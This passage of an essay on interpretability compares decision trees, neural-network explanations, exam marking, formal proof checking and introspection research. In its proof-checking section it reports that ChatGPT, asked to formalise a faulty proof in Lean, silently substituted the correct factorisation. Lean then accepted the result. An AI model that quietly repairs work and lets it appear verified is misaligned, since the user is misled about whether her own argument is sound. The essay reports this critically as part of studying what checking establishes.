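None of this shows that people can follow a path correctly. Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019) knew of only one earlier study that had directly measured whether users could interpret supposedly interpretable models. The researchers asked 1,000 people to work through models by hand and say how the answers would change if an input changed. People made more mistakes when a model required more steps. The results were consistent with the common belief that people find decision trees easier than neural networks.

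*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared ways of presenting the same kind of decision. Larger models made people slower, less accurate and less confident. People were faster, more accurate and more confident with tables, in which each column or row sets out one combination of facts, than with trees or written rules. So some of the difficulty people have with a tree may come from how it is presented, and a bank could reduce that difficulty without changing any decisions.

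Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) studied how a tree's shape affects how easy it is to understand in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* They gave 69 people 98 questions about trees that differed in their depth, number of leaves and number of branches at each node. How far down the tree a person had to go to answer a question mattered most. This supports Lipton's distinction, because someone who needs only a shallow part of a large tree can ignore the rest. *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (2025) cites recent experiments as confirming that a tree's structure largely determines how interpretable it is.

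Freitas (2013), in *Comprehensible classification models*, points out that users may distrust a very small model because it seems too simple for the problem. A loan officer with 30 years' experience may not believe that a tree with one question about income can replace her judgement, even if the records show that it predicts repayment just as well. She would fully understand the tree and still refuse to use it, which is another reason to distinguish trust from understanding.

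Such experiments are good evidence that longer paths cause more mistakes, but their trees are small enough to put in front of a person. Nobody has shown that people can use a tree with a million leaves as a whole, and the two months of reading suggest that they can't.

### Questions about single pixels

So far, every question in the bank's trees has been about something a person cares about. When a tree classifies images, the questions are often about single pixels. MNIST is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels wide and 28 high. A tree that classifies them might check whether the pixel in row 14, column 9 is dark, then whether the one in row 20, column 15 is, and after a dozen such checks label the image "seven".

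You could check every step of the pixel tree and still not know what makes the image a seven. *Interpretability in ML*, an online overview of the field, describes simulatability as being able to go through each step of a model and have it make sense. The pixel tree meets only the first half of this description. Barbiero and colleagues rejected such trees for a similar reason.

AIhub's *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020) also found that a tree's rules are simple to read when the data come in a table of meaningful facts, but less so for images. It raised the question of what it would mean to explain an image's classification when an image has so many separate values.

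Shortening the path doesn't solve this problem. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) counted 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons for a tree's answer to one MNIST image, some of them very different from one another. Reading them all at one per second would take more than 15,000 years. Each reason is a set of pixels whose values guarantee the answer, so the choice of which one to show is fairly arbitrary, and two programs could show different sets and be equally right. The paper therefore looks for ways to summarise them all, such as identifying the pixels that appear in none of the reasons.

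With the loan rule, an applicant with everything in her favour has two sufficient reasons, and a clerk can easily tell her both. But the number of sufficient reasons grows so fast with the number of facts that "the reason for the decision" may stop meaning anything definite, even though the tree followed one path.

### Could you run the tree from memory?

The 2019 essay *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* tried to define a kind of understanding that would matter for AI safety. It began with Lipton's simulatability, but objected that this rules out a powerful game-playing program that searches through possible continuations. If people could carry out the search themselves in reasonable time, they could at least match the program. Yet many researchers would say they understand such a program, because they know its method.

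The essay therefore distinguished two kinds of simulatability. A procedure has decision simulatability if a person can step through it and get the same answer as the model for any input. It has theory simulatability if it passes the essay's blank-paper test, in which a person studies the procedure for a few hours and must then run it from memory, however long that takes. The search program passes this test, and a large neural network fails it.

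A commenter thought the first objection went too far, because training might one day discover a very simple method that people had missed. A model using that method could be better than any human and still easy to step through, although the commenter agreed that deep learning doesn't work this way.

A commenter also objected that a person with enough paper can simulate any program, so what matters must be whether someone can compress the program into something short. The essay's author replied that the test was about what people can do in practice. The commenter then saw that the two ideas differ, because a procedure may have a short description that nobody can find in the time allowed. With the tree that counts yeses, for example, someone who noticed the rule could run it from memory, but someone who studied the million leaves for a few hours without noticing it would fail.

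A commenter pointed out that they couldn't run a large decision tree on blank paper, because they wouldn't remember all its questions and how those fit together. They could build a new tree if they had the data, but they could also train a new neural network. So large trees and neural networks both fail the essay's test. The commenter was happy with that result, and objected only to using the definition while also believing that decision trees are interpretable.

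The essay's author largely agreed about large trees, but the commenter replied that for a complicated task like classifying images, any tree with decent accuracy will be large. If so, small trees are interpretable mainly because people use them for easy problems.

One argument was that a network is theory simulatable after all, since a person with the training data can learn the training method and repeat it. The author replied that this makes the training transparent but leaves the trained model as obscure as before. The same reply applies to large trees. CART's rule for choosing questions takes only a few sentences to describe, but you can't tell from it what the 20-question tree does with a particular applicant.

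I would be wrong to conclude from this that large trees and networks are equally obscure in every sense.

The test was whether a person could run the whole procedure from memory. With the model in front of them, people can trace one applicant's path through a tree in two minutes, but they can't do anything comparable with a large network.

### Using a tree to explain a network

Since small trees are easy to read, some researchers use them to explain networks and other black boxes. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, grow a tree that imitates a black box on all inputs, so that people can read the tree as a global explanation. They tested this on several models, including one that predicts diabetes risk. They argue that the tree mirrors what the black box computes as long as it is a good approximation. Rudin's objection to second models applies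 here too, because the tree can reach the same answers as the black box in a different way.

A related method, tree regularisation, changes the network so that a small tree can imitate it better. Mike Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond Sparsity*, and *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* explains how it works:

1. Run the network on a set of inputs and record its answers.
2. Grow a decision tree that imitates those answers.
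3. Count how many questions the tree asks about each input, and take the average.
4. Add this average to the network's penalty for wrong answers, so that training favours networks that a tree with short paths can imitate.

Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, based on how each small change affects the penalty. The average path length can't be used directly for this because it jumps when the tree gains or loses a question. Wu and colleagues therefore train another network to estimate the path length smoothly, which nearly doubles the training time.

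The penalty limits the average path length, not the size of the tree. Suppose a tree checks for 20 warning signs one at a time, stopping at the first one it finds, and each sign is present in half of all applicants, independently of the others. The tree asks about two questions on average, but its longest path has 20. A low average therefore means a short path for a typical applicant, but an unusual applicant's path can still be long.

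According to the essay, the resulting networks perform about as well as the best alternatives and much better than simple decision trees trained for the same task. But a commenter quoted the finding that each network agreed with its tree on only about 85–90% of test examples, and asked how anyone should interpret the rest. The essay's author replied that the aim was to encourage networks that are easier to inspect, and that the tree wasn't meant to replace the network. When the commenter asked what would happen if something went wrong in a case where the two disagreed, the author had no good answer.

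This is a serious weakness for safety, because people most want explanations of the rare and strange cases. A tree that matched the network everywhere would avoid this weakness, but another commenter observed that you could then use the tree instead of the network.

Such a tree exists for many networks. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, shows how to rewrite a network exactly as a tree. The simplest case is a network whose units pass on their total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a tiny network receives an applicant's income in thousands, *i*, and her number of missed payments, *m*. One unit computes 0.8*i* − 1.5*m* and the other computes *m* − 0.2*i*. The network takes what the first unit passes on, subtracts twice what the second passes on, and approves the loan if the score is above zero. You can replace the units with two questions:

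| Is 0.8*i* − 1.5*m* above zero? | Is *m* − 0.2*i* above zero? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.2*i* − 3.5*m* |
| Yes | No | 0.8*i* − 1.5*m* |
| No | Yes | 0.4*i* − 2*m* |
| No | No | 0 |

For the applicant with an income of 2.6 and one missed payment, the totals are 0.58 and 0.48, so the answer to both questions is yes. Her score is 1.2 × 2.6 − 3.5 × 1 = −0.38, so the tree refuses her, as the network does. In a network with more layers, once you know which earlier units passed on zero, each later unit's total is again a weighted sum of the original inputs, and you can ask whether it is positive.

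Each unit adds a question, so 20 units give a tree with up to 1,048,576 combinations of answers, and 300 units give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations can never occur. In the small example, the last row applies only to someone with no income and no missed payments. But even one path through the larger tree has 300 questions, and each can involve every fact about the applicant. "Is 0.8 times your income minus 1.5 times your missed payments above zero?" is already an odd question for a borrower, and with 50 facts in the sum it would mean nothing to her.

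The bank's press office could therefore truthfully say that its network is equivalent to a decision tree, but this wouldn't help anyone understand the network any better. Whether a tree is interpretable depends on how long its paths are and whether its questions mean anything to the people reading them.

### What a refused customer can ask for

European law sets a similar standard for what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court asked the EU's highest court what this requires, and the EU court ruled on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22.

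According to the press release on the ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her an algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. Mondaq's legal commentary, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, adds that a complex formula or a detailed account of the steps would fail for the same reason.

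If the bank sent a refused applicant its entire million-leaf tree, it would be fully open about its procedure but would almost certainly fall short of this standard. Sending only her path would be better, but the ruling doesn't specify how many steps are too many. Three questions about income, guarantors and missed payments seem concise enough, but twenty might not be, especially if half of them made no difference. The company must also describe what it actually applied, so a short, clear and plausible letter would still fall short if it named the wrong cause.

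The bank may not want to reveal its tree to competitors. The Court said that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law can't have a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the customer's right of access.

The Court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. A decision tree is well suited to this. Izza and colleagues show that each minimal set of facts whose change could reverse a decision corresponds to a path with a different outcome, so a computer can list all these sets quickly, even for a large tree. Under the bank's new policy, an applicant with a good income, no guarantor and a missed payment would learn that either a guarantor or a clean payment record would have got her the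 loan.

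## Judging an exam answer as a check on the student's work

A path through a decision tree lists the tests the tree applied, even if some of them made no difference. A marker has no such record of a student's reasoning, but she can still tell from the written working whether the argument is sound. When an answer is wrong, she can often work out which rule the student was following.

### Justifications and faithful reports

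Suppose an exam asks for a proof that 8,051 is not a prime number, and a student writes, "8,051 = 83 × 97." The marker multiplies 83 by 97, gets 8,051 and gives full marks. The equation proves the claim whether the student tried one prime after another until 83 worked, noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or copied the line from her neighbour.

The line is a justification, meaning it gives reasons why the answer is right, regardless of how the student found it. It isn't a faithful report, because it leaves out how she found the factors.

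A report can also be faithful without justifying the answer. Asked to simplify 16/64, a student crosses out the two sixes and writes 1/4. The answer is right, and the crossing-out is how she got it, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. A marker who wants to know whether the student has proved her answer should prefer the factors of 8,051 to this working, even if the factors came from a lucky guess, because they can be multiplied to check the answer.

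Markers have to be careful about what they add to a student's answer. The teacher who filled in the missing tens column for 36 + 59 did no harm, but in a longer proof, a generous marker may make the argument valid by supplying a step the student could never have found.

### Finding the rule behind wrong answers

A pupil writes 52 − 17 = 45. The right answer is 35, so she loses the mark, but her mistake is evidence of how she subtracts. She may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top, which gives 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4. If so, she would write 83 − 46 = 43. Or she may know how to borrow but forget to reduce the next column, and work out 12 − 7 = 5 and then 5 − 1 = 4. In that case she would write 83 − 46 = 47.

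| Problem | Right answer | Takes smaller digit from larger | Borrows but doesn't reduce the next column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 83 − 46 | 37 | 43 | 47 |
| 68 − 25 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 15,300 − 9,522 | 5,778 | 14,222 | 16,888 |

The first problem can't separate the two faults because its units digits happen to differ by five. The third needs no borrowing, so a pupil with either fault would get full marks on a test of similar problems.

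*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a computer program for making such diagnoses. Later researchers usually cite a 1978 paper by Brown and Burton. The 1977 model divides a skill into small procedures. For subtraction, these include setting out the problem, moving from column to column, finding a place to borrow from, and looking up simple facts such as 13 − 6. The researchers also stored faulty versions of the procedures, or "bugs", averaging two or three for each correct version. The model subtracts properly when all the procedures are correct, and replacing one with a faulty version makes it produce the mistakes of a pupil who has misunderstood that step.

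The program diagnoses a real pupil by running the faulty versions on the problems she has done and keeping those that reproduce her answers. It also tries combinations, since a pupil may both carry wrongly and believe that 8 + 7 is 17. In 1977, going through the single and combined faults for addition and subtraction took about two seconds of computing time.

One boy's teacher had thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic mistakes were random. Brown and colleagues thought so too, until they noticed how many ones were in his answers. When a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and left out the digit he should have written. For 923 + 481, his columns came to 4, 10 and 13 from right to left, and he wrote 114. He made the same mistake in multiplication. When a word problem called for 2,975 + 1,828, he set up the correct sum on scratch paper and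 answered 3,191. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

Teachers can easily settle on the wrong rule for a pupil's mistakes. The researchers turned their model into a game, BUGGY, in which teachers set problems for a simulated pupil and tried to identify its fault. One team saw that the pupil answered 17 + 5 with 13. After trying 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, they decided that whenever a column came to ten or more, the pupil added the two digits of the total together and wrote the result. This rule gives 13, 15 and 23, which matched the pupil's answers. The game then tested them on 21 + 39. Their rule gives 51, but the pupil's answer was 15. Adding up every digit in the problem gives all four answers, as well as the pupil's later answer of 21 for 51 + 1,707. The team went wrong because they tried only problems similar to the first one.

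*Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) reports that the researchers had by then used BUGGY and a successor to analyse several thousand pupils' tests. They said a pupil had a bug only if it produced all her answers on a test, which makes a chance match unlikely. A successful diagnosis therefore predicts which problems she will get wrong and the exact digits of her wrong answers. They found that most systematic errors were small departures from the correct procedure.

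### When no single fault fits

The program can only find a fault that somebody has put into the model. For example, a pupil might write her nines so badly that she later reads them as sevens. Brown and colleagues point out that a model of addition could never diagnose this if it left out the step of copying the problem. Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, tried to avoid listing faults by hand. Their system infers from a pupil's answers how she has wrongly combined basic skills.

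Pupils also switch between faults, which is a harder problem. Brown and VanLehn suggest that a pupil who has never learned part of a procedure will get stuck on some problems and improvise. Suppose a pupil knows how to borrow, but not what to do when the next digit is a zero. On 304 − 106, where the right answer is 198, she might leave the zero alone and write 208. The next day she might take one from the 3 instead and write 108. No single fault produces both answers, although the gap in her knowledge hasn't changed. VanLehn called this "bug migration" in 1990, as quoted in the online summary *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*.

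Pupils also make slips, where they know the right step but do something else. A marker who sees one wrong answer can't tell a slip from a bug, and even a whole test may not be enough. In *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, Orey and Burton (1992; John Burton, not the Richard Burton who worked with Brown) reported that programs of this kind had failed to diagnose about half the children they analysed. *Error patterns*, a 1987 thesis, says that even a successful diagnosis does little to show a teacher how to help the child.

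So this method works well for pupils who consistently follow a wrong rule. For the rest, the marker knows that something is wrong but may need to talk to the pupil to find out what.

### Benny's good marks

Correct answers reveal less about a pupil's method, because several wrong rules may produce them as well as the right one. Erlwanger (1973), in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, describes a twelve-year-old whose marks gave no sign of trouble. Benny's class used Individually Prescribed Instruction, in which children worked alone through printed exercises and moved on when they scored at least 80% on a test. An aide marked their answers against a key. Erlwanger was visiting to help pupils who had fallen behind, but Benny was progressing much faster than average, and his teacher considered him one of her best pupils in mathematics.

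Erlwanger asked Benny to write 2/10 as a decimal, and Benny wrote 1.2. His rule was to add the top and bottom numbers and then put in a decimal point. He used it to get 1.5 for 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4. He knew that his rule gave the same result for many different fractions, but this didn't bother him.

Benny's rule for decimals shows how a student can pass a test despite a misunderstanding. He ignored the decimal points, did the calculation with whole numbers, then counted the decimal places in the question and put that many in the answer. This works for multiplication, so he correctly answered .35 for .7 × .5 and .024 for .2 × .3 × .4. But he used the same rule for addition and got .07 for .3 + .4. If a test had covered only multiplication, his answers would have suggested that he understood decimals.

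The marking also helped him to pass. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to match. He called the search for the answers the teacher wanted "a wild goose chase". The key had only one answer to each question, so he could lose a mark for writing 2/4 where it had 1/2. Benny rightly thought this unfair, but he concluded that his other rejected answers were also correct ones in a different form, so losing marks gave him no reason to doubt his rules.

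Talking to a pupil lets the examiner choose each question based on the last answer. Erlwanger could ask for a sum that wasn't in the exercises, ask why the decimal point went where it did, and compare two answers. When he pointed out that Benny had given .07 for .3 + .4 but .7 for 3/10 + 4/10, Benny saw no contradiction, because the second question had no decimals in it. It would be hard to discover that belief from a page of finished answers. Goldin (1997), in *Observing Mathematical Problem Solving through Task-Based Interviews*, similarly recommends structured interviews for studying children's thinking without relying only on how many answers they get right.

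Erlwanger could check the rules Benny described against Benny's answers to new questions, so he didn't have to take Benny's word for them. Whether people generally know how they reached an answer is a separate question.

But an interviewer can be fooled too. Erlwanger saw Benny for 45 minutes twice a week over eight weeks, including remedial lessons, and by the end Benny seemed to know what he was doing. Five weeks later, Benny correctly wrote 29/10 as 2.9 and 8/100 as .08, but again gave .07 for .3 + .4. Measuring did make him question his rule. He knew that his height and his friend's, 157.5 cm and 145.5 cm, added up to 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30.

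Erlwanger studied one boy, so the case doesn't show how often pupils with good marks follow wrong rules. He blames the programme for much of the trouble but allows that other factors probably contributed. The case does show that a pupil can pass tests for years without understanding the subject.

### A proof checked by computer

In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used AI to prove a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof is an extreme case of a sound answer with an obscure origin. It shows that, under these equations, the speed of a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can grow without limit in a finite time. Whether this could happen was part of one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

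According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, found the proof after working together for 88 hours. In that time they sent one another 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the units in which language models produce text. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, estimate that this is roughly 100 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 760 years to read it all.

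Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof starts from an exact statement of the theorem. The software accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of whether a professor, a student or 10,000 agents wrote it.

The proof passed Lean's checks, and mathematicians agreed that it was correct, but few could learn anything from it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, as saying that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans." He thought it could become useful after serious rewriting.

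A valid proof also doesn't show where its ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a similar approach with Levent Alpöge, told NPR he believed OpenAI had known more about their work than it admitted. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Lean would accept the same proof either way, just as 8,051 is the correct answer to 83 times 97 whether or not the student copied it.

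### What has the computer checked?

Lean checks the theorem as typed, so a person still has to make sure that it is the intended one. For example, the aim might be to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the typed version has "odd numbers" in place of "primes". The typed version is true and easy to prove, but proving it would not establish the intended claim. Gusev and Bernal Neira therefore include comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim in the review.

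The written proof may also differ from the one in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof rewrote the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 it equals −1 and the original equals 1. When asked to put the proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Like the generous marker, ChatGPT had repaired the student's argument. A student who heard only that Lean had accepted her proof would think that what she wrote was correct.

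Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found mismatches there too. One step in the paper controls the size of a function using four extra derivatives (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on). The corresponding step in Lean needs five, so it proves something weaker. At another step, the paper and the Lean code reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean has established the theorem but not every argument in the paper, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

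This matters to anyone who wants to reuse a step from the paper. One remedy is to disclose the difference. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), another fluid-flow paper, has a supplement warning readers that its Lean proof follows the written one only at some steps.

### "Interpretable" or "checkable"?

A written proof is arguably interpretable. A trained reader can say what each line means and why it follows from the last, which is close to what Lipton means when he calls the parts of a model transparent. A good proof can also make clear why a result is true. Someone who sees 8,051 written as 90² − 7² understands where its factors come from, and can use the same idea on 9,991, which is 100² − 3². Even the Navier–Stokes paper might explain something once people have rewritten it. On this view, people can interpret the argument, and it doesn't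 matter that they can't interpret whoever produced it.

But using the word for the Navier–Stokes result without saying this would be misleading, because readers could easily think it means people understand the proof or the AI system that found it.

"Checkable" avoids both suggestions. A computer can check a proof that no person has followed, and the check doesn't show how the system searched or what it will do with the next problem. Benny's correct products were also easy to check, but they gave little indication of what he would do with a sum. With the word "checkable", it is natural to ask whether somebody has checked the theorem, the Lean proof or the paper. Secrecy also becomes easy to spot. In October 2026, Hindustan Times reports, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis, but withheld all 1,147 pages, so outsiders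 could not check it.

"Checkable" therefore seems the better word for a proof that a computer has verified but people do not yet understand. "Interpretable" suits a short proof that a reader can follow, as long as it is clear that what she understands is the argument.

Neither a proof checker nor an answer key would help with the bank's loan decisions. The marker can check the student's answer by multiplying 83 by 97, but nobody can find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan, so the applicant still needs a faithful explanation.

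## Judging an exam answer as a report of how the student thought

A marker can give full marks for "8,051 = 83 × 97" without knowing how the student found the factors. A teacher who wants to know whether the other student really carried the 1 in 36 + 59 needs a faithful report, and the obvious way to get one is to ask the student. The student will probably have an answer ready. Psychologists have tested many such answers, and their accuracy seems to depend mostly on what the questioner asks about and how soon afterwards.

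### Reasons that sound right

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the thinking behind their judgements and choices. In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which the experimenters hoped would make them think of Tide when they had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pair raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when asked why they had said "Tide". They said it was the best-known detergent, their mothers used it, or they liked the box.

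Those answers may not all have been wrong. If 10% of students say "Tide" without the cue and 20% say it with the cue, about half of those who said it with the cue would have said it anyway, and for them "my mother uses it" could be the true reason. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their cues may have been only one cause among several. When they asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them, but these students weren't good at knowing when. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others more students reported one than had probably been influenced.

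In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish, but it's hard to believe that everyone knew and kept quiet.

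People also report influences that weren't there. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moved the students were, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the passage more powerful.

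Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their choices by judging which causes are plausible, based on what their culture has taught them about why people do things, rather than by recalling the actual cause. People mention a stocking's weave rather than its place on the table because only the weave is a plausible reason for liking it.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, went further and got people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked the person why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Even counting everyone who mentioned a swap afterwards, they detected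 no more than 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different.

Three raters, who didn't know which choices were real, compared the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped faces. They found no difference in how emotional, detailed or confident the reasons were. Some people named a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. That can't have been why they chose the first face. Others described the face they had chosen, for example by mentioning a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

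Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness, and they raise the possibility that people invent reasons for their real choices too. Their experiment doesn't settle that, because the experimenter tricked people by showing them a face they hadn't chosen, which is like giving a student a classmate's paper and asking how she got the answer. But the teacher can't assume that a confident, detailed account of the sum is true, because the false accounts in this experiment were just as confident and detailed.

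### Would an outsider have given the same answer?

Nisbett and Wilson proposed a strict test of self-knowledge, in which a person's report must be more accurate than the guess of an outsider who knows only the general situation. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison by swapping language models' explanations for those of other models.

Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, applied the test. Women read a file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts in the file, such as whether she had excellent academic results and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how intelligent, sympathetic, flexible and likeable she was, then said how each fact had affected their judgements. Outsiders who hadn't seen the file guessed what the effects would be. The table gives correlations, where 1 means two sets of figures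 rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and the true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had affected their judgement of intelligence, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the true effects. Everyone knows that good results are supposed to be a sign of intelligence. On the other three judgements, the readers and the outsiders were wrong in much the same way.

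*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their own results may reflect what participants thought the experimenters expected. It also argues that people who give the same explanation as an outsider may still have access to their own thinking. If a driver says she stopped because the light was red, an outsider would say the same, but that doesn't show that she was guessing. Other critics reanalysed the job application experiment with different statistics and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

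Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, point out another problem, which affects any experiment that compares separate groups. Each reader saw only one version of the file. To know that the spilled coffee had changed how much she liked the applicant, a reader would have had to compare her reaction with that of someone who read a file without the coffee. She never made that comparison, so she had no memory of it.

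A recent set of experiments avoids this problem by studying each person separately. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. The homes differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. With so many choices from one person, the researchers could calculate how much weight that person had given to each feature and compare these weights with the ones the person reported.

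The correlation between reported and calculated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a third study, in which people chose between films. The researchers also showed each person's choices to an outsider and paid the outsider to estimate the weights accurately. The outsiders' correlations were 0.17 lower for homes, at about 0.63, and 0.25 lower for films, at about 0.32. So these people passed Nisbett and Wilson's test, even though the outsiders knew much more than the test requires.

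Few decision scientists expected these results. When Morris and colleagues described the task to 147 of them, the average prediction for homes was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more.

People were less good at describing how they had combined the features. Some had weighed every feature, while others had used a shortcut such as looking at only one. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Questionnaires about how well people thought they understood themselves didn't predict who would be accurate.

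The setting also favoured self-knowledge, because the researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and all nine features were in plain view. About half the people in the studies of homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 with those people excluded. These findings are compatible with the stockings experiment, since someone can know how much she cares about kitchens without knowing that she favours whatever is on the right.

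### What the student could remember

Ericsson and Simon think it is too crude to ask whether people can report their own thinking, because the answer depends on what they have in memory. Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time. Some of these also enter long-term memory, and she may be able to recall them later. She can report a step accurately if she attended to it and can still recall it. If asked about a step she never attended to, she has to infer an answer, and Ericsson and Simon think this is why so many of the reports in Nisbett and Wilson's review were wrong.

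Two of Ericsson and Simon's examples are about arithmetic. An adult who adds 3 and 4 just remembers that the answer is 7, so there are no intermediate steps to report. Someone working out 17 × 45 in her head multiplies 5 by 7 to get 35, carries the 3, reaches 315 for 7 × 45, and then adds 450 to get 765. Ericsson and Simon include the carried 3 among the things she would hold in short-term memory and could report.

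The sum 36 + 59 falls between these examples. A child who learned column addition last month has to attend to the 15 and the carried 1, so she should be able to report them. But with enough practice, steps become automatic and no longer pass through short-term memory. An accountant who adds 36 and 59 may have no more to report than someone adding 3 and 4. If Ericsson and Simon are right, a student may become less able to say how she adds as she gets better at it.

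They also reviewed experiments in which people stated a rule and then acted. In one, people sorted cards into two piles and said which rule they were following. They put 71.8% of the cards in the correct pile but stated a correct rule, or one closely related to it, only 48.4% of the time, so it looked as if they knew more than they could say. But someone who doesn't know the rule still has an even chance of choosing the right pile. If *k* is the share of cards for which people knew the answer, then

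*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.718, so *k* = 0.436.

That is close to the 48.4% of the time they stated the rule. When other researchers repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Nisbett and Wilson had relied partly on a puzzle from 1931, and Ericsson and Simon read its results differently. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most soon tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint when he asked how they had got the idea. Ericsson and Simon point out that only people who described the solution as coming to them in a single step left out the hint. They think these people had attended to it too briefly to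 remember it.

This could explain why people forgot the real hint, but another of Maier's results fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory better. He first gave some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. They all said the twirling weight had helped them and the swinging cord had not. A weight on a cord looks like a good source for the idea of a pendulum, so people named it as the cause.

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they were paying attention to, what they planned, and often what intermediate results they reached, but deny that this amounts to knowing the process. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but he couldn't say how he had remembered his uncle's surname. Similarly,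 the student may truthfully report that she got 15 and carried the 1 without knowing how her brain produced 15 from 6 and 9, which her teacher doesn't usually need to know.

### Working written during the sum, and accounts given afterwards

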